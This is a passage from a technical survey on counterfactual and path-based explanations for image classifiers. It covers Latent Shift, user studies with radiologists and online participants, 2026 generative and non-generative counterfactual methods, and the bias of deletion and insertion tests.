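One partial remedy is to compare several classifiers using the same decoder. Cohen and colleagues did this for enlarged hearts. One classifier's map lay mostly on one side of the heart, while another's covered both sides. Both maps came from the same autoencoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. Testing one classifier with several decoders would show which parts of an explanation depend on the decoder.

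### Latent Shift and the two radiologists

The autoencoder in these tests belongs to Latent Shift, a method that Cohen and colleagues designed to be easy to add to an existing classifier. It encodes the X-ray as z = E(x), computes one gradient, and decodes images along a straight line in that direction:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z, x_λ = D(z_λ).

A negative λ removes the features behind the prediction, and a positive λ exaggerates them. The method searches for values of λ that lower the prediction by 30 percent and raise it by 5 percent, then plays the images in between as a short looping video. It also produces a heat map in which each pixel's value is the largest absolute difference between the unshifted copy D(z) and any shifted image. The map shows where the image changed but does not divide the score among the pixels, so completeness does not apply.

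The length of the latent code affected the explanations. With a long code, the copies were accurate, but the changes were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. Details such as the ribs disappeared when the code was very short. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. They were surprised that heat maps from long codes overlapped more with experts' outlines of the disease, even though the videos looked worse. They question how well such overlap measures the quality of an explanation.

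Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 X-rays to test whether Latent Shift's videos help. The classifier had predicted a disease in every image and was wrong in half of them. The radiologists saw each image twice, once with three gradient-based maps, including one from IG, and once with Latent Shift's video and heat map. Each time they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

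Latent Shift raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (SD 0.95, p = 0.01) and in wrong predictions by 0.04 points (SD 1.06, p = 0.57). The researchers had expected confidence in wrong predictions to fall, and they see a risk of overconfidence. Some of the labels may also have been wrong.

The rise for wrong predictions was not significant, but it may still be real. Each method had 240 ratings of wrong predictions. If these were independent, the 95 percent interval for the average change would run from about −0.09 to 0.17, which includes a rise as large as the one for correct predictions. It matters most to a patient that the radiologist can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The average changes for correct and wrong predictions differ by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the study doesn't establish that Latent Shift helps radiologists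 do this.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the results of the same experiment by disease. The results were most encouraging for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. In the video the port shrank, so the radiologist could see what had caused the error. However, with six diseases and 40 ratings in each group, one or two good results could be due to chance.

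Both radiologists preferred Latent Shift, and one of them said the pixels IG marked were scattered all over the place. The same radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung because of a chest tube, and found that neither kind of explanation marked the right pixels for that condition. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the X-rays, at 224 by 224 pixels, were too small to show fine details at the edge of the lung. *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions* later applied Latent Shift to brain scans, lowering the predicted probability of a lesion to below 0.01 and marking the 1 percent of the scan that changed most.

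### Studies with larger groups

Two radiologists are too few to represent the profession, and no one knew for certain which features the classifier used. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using 240 online participants and artificial pictures. The pictures show two kinds of imaginary animal, built from blocks and distinguished by the position of their legs. By design, colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, but background and posture did not. Participants judged which of these attributes the classifier used.

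The classifier was an invertible network, so it could produce its own counterfactuals. It maps an image to a code z = φ(x) and computes the score w · z + b. Adding αw to the code raises the score by exactly α‖w‖², and inverting the network gives the new image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw).

This design has no reconstruction gap and no second model. One group of participants saw counterfactuals made this way, another saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score, and a third saw "concepts", image regions that activate similar internal features. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 participants left after exclusions.

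| Explanation | Overall | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the sorted grid (p = 0.44). They helped participants notice the role of colour, which was hard to spot in the grid because colour was informative only for ambiguous animals. But they also led more participants to believe the background mattered. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

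These participants were partly right. When Sixt and colleagues varied one attribute at a time, changing the background flipped the classifier's label in 2.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for shape. But shape pushed the score in a fairly consistent direction and the background did not, a difference that a yes-or-no question cannot capture. The study still shows that even a perfectly invertible decoder can draw attention to changes that matter little.

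Singla and colleagues tested their GAN with 12 radiology residents. Its generator takes an X-ray and a desired probability c and produces a new image. Training penalises the generator when the classifier's output for that image differs from c. Raising c from 0 to 1 in steps gives a series of images in which the disease gradually appears. The method needs the classifier during training, and the researchers trained a separate GAN for each diagnosis.

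The residents compared these counterfactuals with a heat map, with no explanation, and with images from CycleGAN, a method that translates between healthy and diseased X-rays without using the classifier. Only the counterfactuals from Singla and colleagues significantly improved the residents' understanding of the classifier's decision compared with no explanation. The residents judged their own understanding, so this result does not show that they could predict the classifier's behaviour better.

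CycleGAN produced the most realistic images in this study, with the lowest FID for all three diagnoses. But it changed the classifier's probability by more than 0.8 for only 43 to 57 percent of images, while the GAN trained with the classifier did so for 91 to 98 percent. A realistic counterfactual therefore does not necessarily explain the classifier.

*GANterfactual* had earlier addressed this weakness by adding the classifier to CycleGAN's training. In a user study with X-rays of pneumonia, participants were more satisfied with its counterfactuals than with maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. They also formed better mental models of the classifier and trusted it more. More trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable, and the radiologists' results suggest that confidence can rise without better judgement.

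These experiments compared counterfactual images or videos with other kinds of explanation. None tested attribution along a decoded path, so the evidence that people find counterfactuals helpful does not apply to heat maps computed from those images or videos.

### Two opposite objections from 2026

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generative method explains one black box with another. A counterfactual may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned about typical images, or a flaw in the search, and the user can't easily tell which. They also argue that an audit doesn't need a realistic picture of disease, because the auditor should see any small, medically meaningless change that makes the classifier report a tumour.

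Their alternative uses no generator. To turn an image that the classifier calls healthy into one it calls diseased, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar image, by pixel distance, that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels in that image that is enough for the classifier to call it diseased. A tool called ReX finds these pixels in advance by covering other parts of the image, usually with zeros.
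3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image and move the pixels inside it, step by step, towards the brightness values found in step 2.
4. Stop when the label flips. If it does not flip within a set distance, try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues compared this method with GANterfactual and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. On the brain scans, their better version flipped 85 percent of labels within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, while the generative methods needed larger changes. On the skin lesions, it flipped 67 percent within a distance of 0.48, but the generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed. GANterfactual's counterfactuals also resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture.

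This last finding supports the objection, because a user could easily mistake the GAN's standard picture for what the classifier has learned about tumours. But the generative models may have underperformed because the researchers trained them with default settings on small data sets, with brain scans from only 110 patients. The comparison also favours small changes, and an ordinary adversarial example would probably score better on that measure than every method tested. An altered rectangle shows that the classifier is easily misled at that spot, but not necessarily how it recognises real tumours. Step 2 also relies on partly blanked images, so this method too depends on off-manifold behaviour. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

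He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, object to the classifier's role instead. If the classifier guides the generator, they argue, its biases shape the counterfactual, which may then show a shortcut instead of a realistic difference between the classes. They therefore leave the classifier out. An encoder converts each scan into a StyleGAN2 code w, and further networks split this code into two parts:

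w ≈ c + s.

The common part c holds what healthy and diseased scans share, such as the shape of the brain, and the salient part s holds what is specific to one group. Training penalises the split if another network can use c to predict s or to tell which group a scan came from. To put a tumour into a healthy scan, the method adds the scan's c to the s of a scan with a tumour and decodes the sum. A further step restores fine detail.

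The new method uses the classifier only for evaluation. On brain scans, adding a tumour changed the classifier's label for 95.3 percent of images, with an FID of 27.5. ACE, which uses a diffusion model guided by the classifier, changed the label for 97.7 percent, with an FID of 38.6. For removing tumours, the new method did slightly better than ACE on both measures. It took 0.25 seconds per image, compared with 16 seconds for FastDiME and almost five minutes for DiME.

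These images show how two groups of scans differ, but they are the same for every classifier. If tumour scans more often carry a mark from a particular scanner, the method may add the mark along with the tumour, whether or not the classifier uses it. If the classifier relies on something unrelated to tumours in these data, the images won't show it. He and Gori think shortcuts contaminate the explanation, whereas Kelly and colleagues hope to find them. This continues the 2020 dispute over whether explanations should describe the data, as He and Gori prefer, or the model, as Kelly and colleagues do.

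He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique split into common and salient parts, and that the method cannot discover causes. They also fade in the salient part, s, gradually, producing a series of images over which the classifier's prediction changes smoothly. Adding up the classifier's gradients along this series would give pixel scores that depend on the classifier, although the path itself would come from the data alone.

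### Why deletion and insertion tests are not neutral

Most numerical comparisons between pixel paths and decoded paths use deletion and insertion tests, which rely on off-manifold images with missing pixels. Experiments by Frye and colleagues on spliced digits suggest how much this matters, since their classifier gave informative predictions mainly when most of the pixels came from the original image.

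Off-manifold behaviour can also affect which map wins. Take again the two classifiers f(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) and g(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 50(x₁ − x₂), which agree on every realistic image because the two pixels are always equal there. Both give the image (1, 1) a score of 1. Deleting one pixel gives:

| Deleted pixel | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | −49.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 50.5 |

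For g, a map scores much better on the deletion test if it ranks x₁ first, as IG's does with scores of 50.5 and −49.5. The projected scores of ½ and ½ describe how g behaves on realistic images, but because they are equal, the order of the pixels is random. The test therefore favours explanations that are true to the model. The loan experiment of Chen and colleagues has the same bias, since replacing features with their averages is a form of deletion. The bias is appropriate there because the applicant wants to change the model's output.

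This matters for the 2026 benchmark, in which the decoded line scored below IG in all nine settings, and for the same-endpoint control, in which flow paths and straight lines scored almost the same. Both relied on deletion and insertion, so they are good evidence about which map predicts the effect of removing pixels, but weaker evidence about which map best describes the classifier on realistic images.

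A more realistic filling reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Singla and colleagues filled the deleted regions of their X-rays to match the surroundings. But a realistic filling can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove, for example by completing a half-deleted heart. If a generative model does the filling, the test also depends on a second model, just as an explanation produced with a decoder does.

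Another approach is to retrain the classifier on the remaining features. Frye and colleagues did this for a task with ten features, fitting a separate model to each of the 1,024 possible subsets, and the resulting scores agreed with the on-manifold Shapley values. Fitting a model to every subset is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Retraining also measures how informative the features are in the data, so it favours the data side of the dispute.

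### The four approaches compared

The table compares the practical differences between pixel paths, decoded lines, geodesics and latent search. The first three times are for IG, Enhanced IG and Manifold IG on the pet photographs in the 2026 benchmark. The latent search time is for a plain gradient search with StyleGAN2 at 512 by 512 pixels, so it is only roughly comparable. None of the times include training the decoder.

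| Approach | Realism | Completeness | Time per image | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel path | Low; the images are dimmed, blurred or blended | Holds for the real image | About 1 second | None |
| Decoded line | Higher, but the line can cross regions with little training data | Holds for the decoded copy, or for the real image if straight links join the two | About 2 seconds | Encoder and decoder |
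| Geodesic | Higher, but the path can cut across holes in the data if the metric ignores the decoder's uncertainty | Holds for the decoded copy, or for the real image if straight links join the two | 47 seconds with two rounds of optimisation, far longer with 300 | Encoder and a smooth decoder |
| Latent search | Often high, but the result can be an on-manifold adversarial example | Does not apply, because the output is an image; adding up gradients along the search gives scores for the decoded copy | About 1.6 minutes | Decoder, plus an encoder or an inversion step |
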